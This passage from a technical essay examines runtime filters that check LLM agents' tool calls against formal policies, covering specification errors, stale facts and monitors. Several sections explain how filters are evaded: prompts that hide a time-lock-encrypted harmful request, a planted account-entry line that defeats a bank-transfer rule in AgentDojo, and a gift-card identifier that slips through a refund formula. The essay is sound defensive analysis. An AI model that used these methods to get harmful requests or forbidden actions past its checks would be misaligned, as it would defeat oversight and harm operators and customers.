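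Two simplifications make this possible. The totals never fall, so the program can treat every total above 500 as 501, which leaves 502 possible values in whole dollars. Recipients also don't affect one another, so if any sequence of payments can trigger the rule, payments to a single recipient can too. The program needs to search only the states of one total. Ray's method also covers rate limits, "authenticate before access", and "send nothing after the user revokes permission". Its memory use grows only polynomially with the length of the rules, though its running time may grow exponentially.

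No program can decide, for every rule, whether the rule will ever be triggered if rules may use two counters that can go up, go down and be tested for zero. Two such counters are enough to simulate any computer program, so someone could write a rule that is triggered exactly when the simulated program halts. Deciding whether that rule is ever triggered would mean deciding whether the program halts, which no algorithm can do for every program.

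Counters that only rise can cause the same problem if rules may compare them with each other, because the difference between two rising totals can fall. The rule "Total refunds must never exceed total sales" is therefore outside the class that Ray's method covers, although a person might still be able to analyse it. The filter can still enforce all these rules, because at each call it only has to update its counters and compare them, but developers lose a general way of checking the rules in advance.

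### Why a filter can't recognise every harmful prompt

Some safety products, such as Meta's Llama Guard, classify the text going into or out of a language model instead of checking its actions. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that some models can't be protected by any prompt filter that runs much faster than the model. An attacker can write prompts that produce harmful output but that such a filter can't tell from innocent ones.

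The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to set but slow to solve. The attacker multiplies two large primes $p$ and $q$ to get $n$, picks a random number $r$, and sets the puzzle of finding

$$s=r^{2^t}\bmod n.$$

Anyone who knows $p$ and $q$ can take a shortcut by first reducing the exponent modulo $(p-1)(q-1)$. As far as cryptographers know, everyone else has to start with $r$ and square $t$ times in a row, and adding more processors doesn't help.

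The attacker encrypts a harmful request with a key derived from $s$, then disguises the puzzle and the encrypted request as a string of random bits. The attacker has a language model write an ordinary-looking prompt, using these bits in place of the random numbers that normally help choose each word. The target model recovers the bits from the words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. A filter without time for $t$ squarings can read the innocent prompt but not the request hidden in it.

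Ball and colleagues show that rewording every prompt to scramble the hidden bits fails as a defense if the attacker can hide the request with a watermarking scheme that survives the rewording. However, fully provable watermarking of that strength doesn't exist yet.

The theorem's practical importance depends on its premises. No one has proved that the puzzle is hard, but decades of experience suggest it is. Innocent prompts must be varied enough to hide the bits, which is realistic for a chatbot but not for a menu with five buttons. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) state the result on the condition that the filter uses substantially less computation than the model. Ball and colleagues defend this condition by arguing that a filter as powerful as the model would itself need aligning. The theorem also assumes that the filter has no access to the model's internals.

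The most restrictive premise is that somebody has built the model to decode such prompts. Ball and colleagues concede that its behaviour may be contrived, but note that attacks that once looked artificial have later succeeded. In 2016, for example, a thief used a flaw that had been considered theoretical to steal over $60 million from contracts on the Ethereum blockchain. Such cases are a good reason not to rely on a prompt filter to guard a model whose developer might be malicious, though they are not evidence that any model now in use solves hidden puzzles.

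### Checking the call instead of the prompt

The refund filter checks the order and the amount, so it doesn't need to recognise harmful prompts. A hidden request might well cause the model to propose a forbidden refund, but the filter would still make the same checks.

Ball and colleagues also prove a theorem about filters on a model's output, which seems closer to this case. They construct harmful outputs that no efficient filter can tell from safe ones, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. But whether one of these outputs is harmful depends on the solution to a puzzle hidden inside it, and the filter can't compute that solution. They note that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to determine. Their broader conclusion, that filters outside the model can't achieve safety, therefore doesn't rule out a filter that enforces a cap on refunds.

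Policies are harder to enforce on calls that contain free text or code. A filter can check an email's recipient as easily as a refund's amount, but the body could contain a hidden message that no efficient filter would detect.

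## Whether the written rule says what was meant

Even when a filter can enforce a rule, such as a cap on refunds, it enforces the rule as written in the specification. Premise P2 is that the specification means what the people behind the policy meant. A solver can't check this premise because it takes only formulas, and the policy is in ordinary language. It can find two rules that contradict each other, or a rule that no call could satisfy, and it can compare one formula with another. But before it could compare the specification with the policy, somebody would have to translate the policy into a formula, which could also be wrong.

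### A refund to a gift card that doesn't exist

The retail policy in Agent-C's tests requires a refund to go to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* explains that the gift card must be in the customer's account, and that the clause is meant to stop people from diverting refunds. The published specification is

$$\mathrm{same}(\text{order},\text{payment})\;\lor\;\mathrm{contains}(\text{payment},\text{"gift\_card"}),$$

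where "payment" is the identifier that the model writes into the tool call. The first half looks up the order and is true if the identifier matches the last payment method recorded there. The second half looks for the letters "gift_card" in the identifier and consults no database at all. The developers call the formula a faithful translation, but it departs from the policy in several cases.

| Where the refund goes | Policy | Formula |
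|---|---|---|
| A PayPal account that didn't pay for the order | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| A gift card in the customer's account | Allowed | Allowed |
| A gift card in a stranger's account | Forbidden | Allowed |
| A gift card number that doesn't exist | Forbidden | Allowed |
| The credit card that paid first, before the customer switched to PayPal | Unclear | Forbidden |

Suppose a customer who paid by credit card asks for the refund to go to `gift_card_0000000`, which is in nobody's account. The identifier contains the right letters, so the solver, Z3, correctly returns "sat". Agent-C lets the call through, and its theorems still hold.

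The last row of the table is a different kind of disagreement. Customers may change the payment method while an order is pending, and the shop then repays the old method and charges the new one. In the policy, "original payment method" means the replaced one, so a literal reading would send a later refund to a credit card that the shop has already repaid. The formula sends the refund to the PayPal account that replaced the card, which is almost certainly what the shop wants.

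Agent-C's other rules don't close the gift-card gap. The identity rule checks who owns the order but not who owns the card. In the developers' published example of the confirmation rule, the customer's approval covers a tool name and an order number but no payment method, and a fraudster would approve the refund anyway. Agent-C has a suitable read function, `payment_method_works`, which returns true if the customer has the payment method and it is usable. Requiring it in the second half of the formula would exclude strangers' cards and invented ones, though "usable" might also exclude an empty gift card, which can still receive a refund. The developers' instructions for writing rules reserve this function for exchanges and for changes to items in a pending order.

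The refund tool itself might reject an unknown card. If so, no money would move, but the protection would come from the tool's code, which the theorems don't cover.

The tests couldn't have exposed the problem either. In both adversarial cases about misdirected refunds, the customer asks for the refund to go to a PayPal account. Two other cases involve a gift card that isn't in the customer's account, but the customer wants to use it to pay for a pending order.

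### Rules written by language models

Writing formal rules takes expertise, so many developers now have language models do it. Agent-C's developers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the retail policy, descriptions of the tools and a worked example, and had it write the rules. They print one of its rules beside their own version, which lets the agent open a customer's profile only if an earlier lookup found that same customer. The model's clause, as printed, requires only that some lookup by email succeeded, so an agent that has identified one customer could open another's profile. The model also added six conditions about other tools but joined them with "or", so they have no effect unless the agent uses every one of those tools. The developers describe both versions as correct.

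Some systems check the rules that a language model has extracted before using them. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a compiler that turns a written policy into a filter on tool calls. A language model extracts candidate rules several times, and the compiler keeps those that recur. Ordinary code then compares each remaining candidate with the list of tools and their arguments, without a solver or a second model.

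The extracted rules often could not have worked. From "authenticate the user before any action", the model produced a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two lookup tools that perform authentication, so no conversation could start. Another rule required the customer's approval for eight tools that only read data, such as checking a flight's status. The compiler repaired or rejected 37% of 79 candidate rules for an airline and 13% of 53 for a shop because of structural defects like these. After all its steps, 10 rules remained for the airline and 5 for the shop. A larger commercial model made some of the same mistakes, with six of its 91 candidate rules reading an argument that the tool didn't have.

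Some rules are well formed but block legitimate work. To find them, Yu and colleagues replay recordings of an unfiltered agent and count how many calls each rule would have blocked in runs that completed the task. One rule written during development would have blocked 95.9% of those calls.

*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) uses a similar loop for Cedar, an authorisation language that Amazon released as open source. A model writes the rules, a program checks them for syntax errors, unknown names and contradictions, and the model tries again.

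These checks mostly find rules that are broken or too strict. The gift-card formula would pass them because it uses an argument that the refund tool has, contradicts nothing and blocks no honest customer. Yu and colleagues ran into this kind of error in a test with a travel agent, where an attacker got an entry into the user's calendar because the compiled precondition was weaker than the clause it came from.

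### The case for a solver, and Amazon's figures

The argument for translating policies into logic is that language models reason unreliably and solvers don't. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (An, Bayless and colleagues) gives an example about a park. Admission costs \$50, or 75% of that in the low season. Seniors get 40% off, but any discount carries a \$10 fee. Visitors can cover up to half the price with credits that cost 60 cents per dollar, but using them caps the discount at 25%. Tax adds 10%. A senior with \$35.40 asks whether that is enough in the low season, and a chatbot answers no.

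A solver found a counterexample to the chatbot's answer. A visitor who buys \$15 of credits for \$9 gets a smaller discount but pays \$35.34 in all, which is less than the \$35.75 total with the full discount. The obvious calculation, which applies the full discount, supports the chatbot's answer, and two Claude models accepted that answer.

The system that uses this solver is Automated Reasoning checks (ARc), a commercial service from Amazon. It checks a chatbot's statements about a policy rather than an agent's tool calls. A language model first splits the policy document into passages and translates each into variables and rules, and people can then review the result. When the chatbot answers a question, three language models separately translate the question and answer into premises $P$ and a conclusion $C$. A solver compares the translations, and by default ARc abstains unless all three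 agree. If they do, and $M$ is the translated policy, ARc returns "Valid" when

$$M\land P\;\models\;C,$$

meaning that the conclusion is true whenever the policy's rules and the premises are.

The solver's step is exact, but *FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) argues that the error has only moved into the translation. Models choose the wrong quantifier, drop a "not", leave out a premise or add a clause that the text doesn't contain, and the solver then reasons correctly from the wrong formula. *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026), which uses agents to translate programs and their intended properties into a formal language, warns against treating its own result as end-to-end verification, because nobody has formally established that all the translations are right.

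An and colleagues report "soundness" above 99%, but they don't use the word in the usual sense, in which one wrong approval would be enough to make a filter unsound. They define it as

$$1-\frac{\text{wrong approvals}}{\text{all decisions}}=1-\frac{10}{1689}=99.4\%.$$

ARc returned "Valid" only 179 times, and 10 of those approvals were wrong, or about one in 18. It also approved only 14.9% of the correct answers. The measure used is the share of all answers that were not wrongly approved, so a system that rejected everything would score 100%. One that approved everything would still score 67%, because two thirds of the answers in the test were correct. An and colleagues acknowledge that the measure rewards abstention, but they chose it because their customers want to know how likely any given request is to end in a wrong approval. The one-in-18 figure would be more useful to a person who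 has just received a "Valid" verdict.

An and colleagues ran 563 questions and answers about 59 documents three times each. They made the wrong answers by mechanically altering correct ones, for instance by removing a condition or reversing a claim, and they note that real chatbots may make different mistakes. Nobody had reviewed the translated policies.

When three language models judged the answers directly, without a solver, and had to agree, 92.4% of their approvals were right. With a solver and a single translation of each answer, 92.2% of ARc's approvals were right, and it approved slightly fewer correct answers. On these documents, the solver by itself brought no visible gain in accuracy, as one would expect if most of the errors came from translation. Requiring three translations to agree raised ARc's figure to 94.4% but nearly halved the share of correct answers it approved.

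A filter on tool calls has less to translate than ARc does. A refund call already has named arguments, so only the policy needs translating, and that happens once, before deployment. People have time to check the translation, but any error they miss will affect every call.

### Human review, repeated translation and abstaining

The first reply to Clark and Katz's objection is that people can review the translation. In *interwhen* (2026), a language model turns retail rules into checking code, using the proof language Lean for verification. A person then has to confirm only that the formal specification agrees with the written policy and that its rules don't conflict, but this amounts to confirming premise P2.

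Amazon's experience suggests that review is worth the effort. An and colleagues had people spend several hours refining the translation of Ryanair's refund policy. On 62 test answers, wrong approvals fell from two to none and correct approvals rose from 11 to 20, out of a possible 44. But the test was small, and only about a third of the answers were held out from the refinement.

The reviewers had to settle questions that the policy left open. For example, it offers a possible refund when a flight is delayed by at least five hours, but doesn't make clear whether passengers who took the delayed flight also qualify. The solver also reported a contradiction in the translated rules. One passage of the policy denies refunds to anyone who didn't travel on a flight that operated, while a later one grants them to passengers who were denied boarding. The translation had turned these into two rules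 without exceptions, which conflicted when a passenger was covered by both.

Reading formulas is hard, though, and one 274-page document produced 1,467 rules. ARc therefore also has the solver generate examples that the translated policy permits or forbids, which a person can judge without reading logic. Most shop managers would miss the flaw in the gift-card formula but object to an example in which a refund goes to a card that doesn't exist.

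Another reply is to translate more than once and compare the results. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett have a model translate a formula back into English and then into logic again. A formal tool checks whether the two formulas are equivalent, and they treat agreement as evidence that the translation is faithful. Clark and Katz point out that a systematic error can survive the round trip. If the first translation drops the word "existing" from the refund rule, the English version will lack it too, and the second formula will match the first. Several models can also agree because they all make the same mistake.

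Clark and Katz's *FOL-Proof* checks a model's translation without using a language model as the judge. It analyses the English sentence with a hand-built grammar, derives the possible readings as formulas, and uses Z3 to check whether the model's formula is equivalent to any of them. It certifies the formula if it finds a match, rejects it if a complete search finds none, and otherwise abstains. When it gives a verdict, it is almost always right on four sets of test sentences. The logic it covers has no arithmetic, so it couldn't check a translated cap on refunds.

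A certified formula may not express what the writer meant. "Every student read a book" can mean that each student read some book or that they all read the same book. Clark and Katz cite audits of translation datasets in which up to 48% of sentences had more than one legitimate reading. *FOL-Proof* certifies a formula that matches any one of these readings, so a team that wants a particular one still has to choose it.

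Ambiguity also makes translation error rates hard to interpret. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) has several models write formulas about the order of events and uses the differences between them to guide revisions. It reports 96.4% and 100% accuracy on its two strictest datasets, but it first removed 48% of the benchmark data because of ambiguities and inconsistencies. A company translating its refund policy can't leave out the unclear parts. For driving laws, the main obstacle was that the formulas lacked basic terms for things the laws mention, much as the shop's database has no entry for whether a coat has been worn.

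Abstaining is the most cautious response. When a translation is doubtful, the system refuses or asks a person, but ARc's figures show that this also loses many correct answers. Abstaining only helps when there is a visible sign of doubt, and there is none when the models agree on the wrong formula.

### Valid answers that mislead

Even with a correct translation, a system that writes text for people can mislead them. *Logical Soundness Is Not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao, 2026) gives an example. If tariffs for France will rise by 10%, it follows logically that tariffs will rise for France or for some other European countries. But most readers of that statement would infer that other countries might be affected, which nothing supports.

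A shop's chatbot could mislead customers in the same way. Suppose every customer may return an unworn coat within thirty days, with or without a receipt. "If you have a receipt, you can return the coat" follows from that policy, so a solver would approve it. But a customer without a receipt would probably keep the coat, because people often hear "if" as "only if".

Chan and colleagues argue that many users, if shown the logical derivation and left to decide, couldn't do so reliably, especially at scale, and that giving the job to a language model brings the original problem back. They suggest having a model list what readers would probably infer from a statement, then checking each inference against the known facts. The model may invent inferences that no reader would draw, as they acknowledge, so this check would carry no guarantee.

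A refund call has no implied meaning, so a filter on such calls doesn't need to interpret any in the output. But the filter can still miss implied meaning in the policy. "Customers may cancel within 24 hours" implies that they may not cancel later, but a literal translation doesn't forbid it, as in the draft specification by Winston and colleagues.

### Scoring a filter against its own rules

A test that scores a filter with the filter's own formulas can't reveal an error in them, because the scoring contains the same error. This matters for Agent-C's experiment with model-written rules, in which Qwen3-8B got the same conformance and utility on ordinary retail tasks as it did with the hand-written rules. Agent-C concludes that language models can translate policies effectively. But unless the model-written rules were scored against the hand-written ones, which the paper doesn't report, the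 conformance was bound to match. The matching utility is better evidence, since utility depends on the final state of the database, but it shows only that the new rules don't obstruct honest customers. The weak rule about profiles would do harm when a customer asks for someone else's profile, which ordinary customers don't do.

Yu and colleagues scored their compiled rules against a separate reference encoding of the policy. The share of database-changing calls that broke the reference rules fell from 66.3% to 2.6% in the airline test and from 30.8% to 6.9% in the retail test. The remaining violations show that this test can detect faults in the compiled rules. But its results depend on which reading of the policy the reference encodes. Under a more permissive reading of the clause requiring the customer's confirmation, the unfiltered airline agent broke the rules in 36.8% of those calls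 instead of 66.3%, although its behaviour was the same.

Human labels give a more independent check. Amazon's data included 14 questions that people had marked as unanswerable from the documents. An and colleagues had a language model revise its answers up to ten times using ARc's feedback, and ARc eventually approved an answer to one of the 14. When three language models judged the answers instead, they approved answers to nine.

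Developers can also audit the formulas by hand or write test cases from the policy without looking at the specification. Soteria reports a manual audit that corrected wrongly encoded rules. For the refund rule, one test case in which a customer requests a refund to a nonexistent gift card would be enough.

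## Precondition checks and the facts they read

A filter that encodes the policy perfectly can still allow a forbidden refund if the facts it reads are false. Suppose a customer asks for a refund 45 days after delivery, but the courier scanned the package late, so the delivery date in the database is 20 days too late. The filter calculates 25 days, which is within the 30-day limit, and allows the call. The rule and the arithmetic are correct, but premise P3, that the facts the checks read are true, has failed.

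A tool's contract consists of preconditions, which must be true before a call runs, and postconditions, which must be true afterward. In an example from He and colleagues, a payment tool requires a positive amount and a valid payment method, and guarantees a confirmation number.

Let $u$ be the proposed call, $s$ the true state, and $\hat s$ the state according to the data the filter reads. The filter evaluates the precondition as $P(u,\hat s)$, but the guarantee needs $P(u,s)$. The inference

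$$P(u,\hat s)\,\land\,\hat s=s\;\Rightarrow\;P(u,s)$$

depends on the equation in the middle, at least for the facts that $P$ mentions. A solver can't establish that equation, because it works with whatever values it receives.

### Where the facts come from

The table lists common sources of facts, roughly from most to least trustworthy. Sensors are hard to place because some are far more reliable than others.

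| Source | Example | What can make it false |
|---|---|---|
| Database read at the time of the call | The order's owner | A wrong entry, or a change after the read |
| Clock | Hours since booking | A wrong clock, or a time that the model supplies |
| Sensor | Distance to an obstacle | A fault, noise or bad conditions |
| Earlier tool result | The order's status ten calls ago | Any change since then, or text that an attacker planted |
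| User's statement | "I ordered it by mistake" | A lie or an error |
| Model's own claim | "The customer has agreed" | An invention, or an attacker's instruction |

Agent-C's read functions query the database, and NOMOS never takes a fact from the model. *Reason Less, Verify More* shows how much a database read can matter, using the airline tasks of τ²-bench. The tools in these tasks accept any well-formed call, so a cancellation that the policy forbids goes through without an error. In 78% of failures by GPT-4o-mini, a small model, the database ended up wrong although no tool had reported a problem.

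The researchers put four hand-written checks against the database, which they call gates, in front of the tools. In one task, the customer lies about a time to get a forbidden cancellation. Agents with the gates passed all 16 attempts, while agents without them passed at most one in 16. Over all 50 tasks, with five trials each, the gates raised GPT-4o-mini's success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%. A repeat with 15 new trials per task gave almost the same gain. GPT-5.2's rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but nobody repeated that test.

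A badly written gate can make wrong decisions even when it reads the right facts. Judged against the benchmark's reference solutions, all 161 calls that the cancellation gate blocked were wrong, but 40 of the 42 that the baggage gate blocked were calls the reference solution makes. The gates also allow a call if their own code crashes. This keeps a bug from blocking legitimate calls, but it makes the filter unsound, because a missing record that crashes a gate can let a forbidden call through.

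Some facts aren't in any database. The retail policy lets customers cancel an order if they no longer need it or ordered it by mistake. A filter can check that the stated reason is one of those two, but not that it is true.

### The gap between check and use

Even a true fact can become false before the filter's decision takes effect:

1. The filter reads that an order belongs to Ben, the customer in the conversation, and approves a refund.
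2. A member of staff notices that the shop had attached the order to the wrong account, and moves it to Carla's.
3. The refund runs and pays Ben.

Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. It has long existed in operating systems, where an attacker could swap a file after a program had checked it. Language-model agents tend to make the gap longer, because the model needs processing time between reading a fact and acting on it. A slow filter adds to the delay, and Agent-C can wait up to two minutes for its solver.

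Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, examined 66 tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel jobs for agents. In 56 of them, a later call relied on data that something else could have changed after the agent read it. In their Slack tests, an average of 1.7 seconds passed between the two calls. Combining the calls into a single tool cut this to 0.07 seconds, which leaves much less time for a change but doesn't prevent one.

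Web pages are harder still, because an agent can't freeze a page while it chooses an action. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, tested ten open-source browser agents, and all ten failed on at least one kind of page change. One task was to buy a ticket if it cost no more than \$600. The page showed \$500 when the agent read it, then changed to \$700 before the agent clicked. Their remedy records changes to the page while the model chooses an action, checks for them before the click, and cancels the click if it finds any. This still leaves a gap of about a tenth of a second between the last check and the click.

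### Locks, transactions and a second check

An organization that controls its own database can completely close the gap between checking a precondition and acting on it. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) compared ways of doing so in PostgreSQL, a widely used database. They took 16 operations, such as restarting a failed job or granting someone access, and had another program change the data between the check and the action. Some of the changes made the operation unsafe and others were harmless.

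A check followed by a separate write produced unsafe results in 45.5% of trials, the same rate as no check. The remedies in the table produced no unsafe results under the conditions the contracts covered.

| Remedy | How it works | Harmless changes that blocked the action | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version check | The write runs only if the record's version number is unchanged | 80% | 0.10 ms |
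| Second check at the write | The write command includes the precondition | None | 0.19 ms |
| Row lock | Other programs must wait to change the record | None | 0.52 ms |
| Serializable transaction | The database detects conflicts and makes one side retry | None | 0.68 ms |

These delays are negligible compared with the time a language model takes. Blocked work, retries and waiting are the larger problems. If the agent held a lock while the model was choosing an action, the shop's staff could be unable to edit an order for several seconds, so a filter should take the lock only after the model has chosen.

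The forced timing exaggerates the everyday risk. When changes arrived at random, a separate check just before the write let through unsafe results in at most 0.2% of attempts. An operator concerned only with accidental changes may find that rate acceptable, but an attacker who can choose when the change happens is much more likely to succeed.

The version check also showed why a filter shouldn't rely on the model for facts. When the check used the version number that the model wrote in its call, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes. One model, Phi-4-mini, wrote a different number from the one it had seen in 43.7% of its calls, and the wrong number sometimes matched the record's new version. No unsafe writes occurred when the software around the model stored the number instead.

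None of these remedies can check a condition that the contract omits. Zheng and colleagues tested five dangers of this kind, including the deletion of a file that another job had just started to use. The second check, made at the write, stopped none of them. The version check stopped three, because it blocks the write if the record has changed at all, even if nobody had foreseen that the change would matter.

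The file deletion was difficult to fix because the list of jobs using the file was in a different table. Adding a check to the delete command that no job was using the file failed in all 100 trials in which another job was being added to the list during the deletion, because the command could use a snapshot taken before the new entry was complete. The fix worked only when the program deleting the file and the program adding the job both locked the same record first. Locking added about 0.2 milliseconds, but it also required changing the program that added jobs.

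A database can't undo an email or a bank transfer. *Cordon* (2026) proposes transactions that cover a whole agent task and hold back such outside effects until a final validation passes. As with edit automata, this helps only when the agent can continue without the real results.

Zheng and colleagues also measured how often agents retried an unsafe action after a block. Four small open-weight models did so after 48.2% of blocks when they received only a notice that the version had changed and a possibly outdated copy of the data, and after 1.6% when the message gave the failed condition and its current value. The filter would have blocked the retries too, but an agent that keeps retrying isn't completing its task.

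### Soteria's contracts

In Soteria, the system by He and colleagues, the model writes a plan before acting. Soteria uses contracts to verify the plan and to check the tool calls. The plan is a flowchart in which each step makes at most one tool call and the results determine which step comes next. For example, a plan for cancelling a reservation might be to look up the booking, calculate its age, and cancel it if it is at most 24 hours old.

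Soteria translates the plan into Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. For each step $q$, it builds a formula $\Sigma(q)$ that describes what is true when the plan reaches that step. If $g$ is the condition for taking a branch, a call to tool $a$ with arguments $v$ passes when

$$\Sigma(q)\land g\;\Rightarrow\;P_a(v),$$

where $P_a$ is the tool's precondition. Soteria then adds the tool's postcondition, $Q_a(v,r)$, to the formula for the next step, with $r$ standing for the result. Dafny also checks that the plan can't get stuck and that every path through it obeys the policy. It would reject the cancellation plan above, because the airline forbids cancelling a booking once the passenger has flown any part of it, and the plan never checks for that. The model gets up to eight retries to repair a plan. If no plan passes in full, Soteria uses the best partly verified one.

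Dafny never runs the airline's tools, so the proof takes their results from the postconditions. He et al. explicitly assume that whenever a call meets a tool's precondition, the real tool satisfies its postcondition.

While the agent works, a monitor checks each call before it runs, first against the tool's precondition and then against the policy rules. It goes through the record of calls directly, without a solver. After the call, it checks the result against the postcondition. If the cancellation tool returns a reservation that isn't marked as cancelled, Soteria aborts the whole task, because the contract is evidently false and anything Dafny proved from it is no longer reliable. The abort can't undo the call that exposed the problem. The check also depends on the tool's report, so a tool that reported a cancellation without making it would pass.

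Most of Soteria's policy rules read their facts from earlier tool results. Before the agent cancels an order, it must have looked up the order and received the status "pending". As printed, the rule doesn't limit how old that lookup can be, and one "pending" result satisfies it even if a later lookup returned "delivered". The retail tools would refuse the call because they check the status themselves. The airline's cancellation tool makes no such check, so the cancellation would go through even if the passenger had flown since the agent's lookup. The 24-hour rule is also weak. It requires the agent to calculate the booking's age from the real booking time, but the model supplies both times in the calculation, and the rule doesn't require the other one to be the current time.

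Writing the rules took a few hours for each of the three benchmarks, most of it spent reading the policies and checking drafts written by a language model. There are 24 formulas for the airline, 33 for the shop, and 41 for Toolathlon, a benchmark of long jobs with files and other software. Even after the researchers' audit, at least one weak rule remains in the published list. Refunds should go to a payment method in the customer's profile or in the order, but the formula accepts any method once the agent has looked up the order. Other rules already require that lookup before every refund, so this formula never blocks a refund that they would allow.

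Soteria conformed fully on the 207 tasks and completed more of them without a violation than any alternative did. With Claude Opus 4.6, it completed 88.0% of airline tasks without a violation, against 56.0% for the best alternative, and 90.4% of retail tasks, against 46.5%. On Toolathlon, the figures were 18.6% and 11.6%. The advantage is less certain with GPT-5.4-mini. Over five runs of the airline tasks with fewer planning retries, Soteria averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec 48.0%, and their confidence intervals overlapped.

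The monitor accounts for most of the gain in conformance. In the airline tests, GPT-5.4-mini conformed in 74% of tasks with an unverified plan and 80% with a verified one, and reached 100% only with the monitor. Planning also costs money. An airline task with Claude Opus 4.6 cost about 80 cents with Soteria and 32 cents without a filter.

### Facts that an attacker can plant

An earlier tool result may be wrong because an attacker wrote part of it. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, using existing recordings of agent runs. They fed the recordings to MonPoly, which checks a sequence of events against rules about data, order and time. Many of the runs came from AgentDojo, where attackers hide instructions in emails and other data to hijack the agent. They also used STAC, a set of 483 attacks that cause harm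 through a series of innocent-looking tool calls.

The first five rules required approval before risky kinds of action, such as payments and deletions. The rules flagged 70.1% of the 1,931 successful attacks on GPT-4o in AgentDojo and 71.8% of the STAC attacks, but also 29.3% of 123 harmless AgentDojo runs. AgentDojo's records contain no approvals, so the rules flagged every risky action and did no better than a list of keywords would have.

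A more specific rule flagged a bank transfer only if the payee's account number had never appeared as a sender or recipient in earlier account data. On the banking tasks, this cut false alarms from 44% to 24% of harmless runs, while detection of successful attacks fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. The researchers then planted one line of text, formatted like an account entry, that contained the attacker's number. With that line in place, the rule no longer flagged 94% of the 403 runs it had flagged before. The same method defeated a similar rule about email recipients in 99% of 203 runs.

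The repaired rule accepts a number only if it came in the response to a lookup that the agent actually made. After this change, the planted lines never worked, and detection and false alarms stayed the same. The two versions of the rule had performed identically without the planted lines, so a benchmark that didn't include this attack couldn't have shown that the original was unsafe. The repaired rule still relies on the bank's records, where an attacker who sent the victim one cent would appear as a genuine sender.

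Existing benchmarks can't test many rules of this kind because their records leave out the necessary facts. The records in AgentDojo, STAC and R-Judge have no timestamps and don't show whether data came from a trusted source. To test a rule that consent must be less than 24 hours old, Kekatos and colleagues had to write their own logs. They propose recording twelve fields for each event, including its time, the source of its data and the approval for it.

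More fields won't help if nobody has a chance to approve anything. In AgentDojo, the user sends one message at the start and the agent does the rest alone. In τ-bench, where the policy requires agents to ask first, the user gave permission before a database change in 52.5% of 1,980 recorded conversations.

### One faulty sensor

The Boeing 737 MAX had an automatic function called MCAS, which pushed the aircraft's nose down when the angle between the wings and the oncoming air became too steep. MCAS issued its own commands rather than checking existing ones, but like a filter, it depended on the facts it read being correct. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, and MCAS used only one at a time.

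On 29 October 2018, the sensor MCAS was using on Lion Air flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesia's accident investigators listed the reliance on a single sensor among the contributing factors. Less than five months later, a false reading triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, and another 157 people died.

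The US Federal Aviation Administration required new software before the aircraft could carry passengers again. The software compares the two sensors and disables MCAS if they disagree too much, because with only two readings it can detect that one is wrong but not which. Auto GCAS similarly turns itself off when a supporting subsystem fails. Turning off a function is reasonable only if the aircraft is safe enough without it. The comparison also misses any fault that shifts both readings by the same amount.

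### Monitors for the premises

Comparing two sensors is a simple way to monitor a premise while the system runs. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, in *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, propose doing this for every premise of a safety proof. Their example is an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline and uses neural networks to interpret its sonar. The proof that it won't hit an obstacle assumes, among other things, that the vehicle responds to commands as the model predicts, and that the error in the measured distance to an obstacle is small:

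$$|D_T-D_O|\le\varepsilon.$$

Here $D_O$ is the measured distance and $D_T$ is the true one. The vehicle can't observe $D_T$, so the monitor can only estimate the probability that this premise holds, using evidence such as how blurred the sonar image is. Some premises matter only some of the time. An error in the measured distance, for example, is harmless when the vehicle has detected no obstacle, because it isn't using that distance.

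In later work, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, combine the estimates into one. Let $A$ mean that enough premises hold for the proof to apply. The system is then certain to be safe, so

$$\Pr(\text{safe})\ge\Pr(A).$$

A monitor that overstates the probability of $A$ by at most $e$ therefore also overstates the probability of safety by at most $e$. Its estimate can be too low, because the system may be safe even when a premise fails.

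They tested this on the underwater vehicle and on a standard control problem in which a car has to climb a hill, monitoring two premises in each. Multiplying the two monitors' outputs predicted safety better than either monitor alone. A random safe run of the car scored higher than a random unsafe run 78% of the time, compared with 70% for the better single monitor. For the underwater vehicle, the figure rose only from 80% to 82%. In the range of scores where the error was largest, the combined scores overstated the chance of safety by an average of about 18 percentage points in both tests.

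These monitors need premises of their own. They have to be calibrated on data that resembles the real mission, and their main error bounds assume a form of independence between the premises. That assumption can be dangerous for backup sensors. If two sensors are each right 90% of the time and fail independently, at least one is right 99% of the time. But if they always fail together, for example because murky water blinds both, at least one is right only 90% of the time.

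Some premise must always go unchecked, but a monitor is still useful if its own premises usually hold when the premise it checks fails. For example, the version check in PostgreSQL checks that nothing relevant has changed since the agent read the record, and it assumes that every relevant change raises the version number. It missed the new job that had started using the file, because that job was recorded in another table, but it caught every unsafe change to the record itself.

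The system also needs a useful way to respond when the monitor gives a low score. Ruchkin and colleagues suggest that the vehicle could try to restore confidence or abandon the mission, but they leave the method for future work.

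## Predictions about the physical world and the fallback

Even if every reading is correct, a filter on a moving machine has to predict what the machine will do next. The distance sensor on the braking car measures where the obstacle is now. Whether the car can stop in time depends on the brakes, the tyres and the road, which the filter represents only as equations. Premise P4 is that these predictions are right and that the fallback works.

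### The car's guarantee, step by step

Let $d$ be the distance to the obstacle, $v$ the car's speed towards it, and $a$ the strongest braking the car can manage. A car that brakes as hard as it can travels $v^2/(2a)$ before it stops, so

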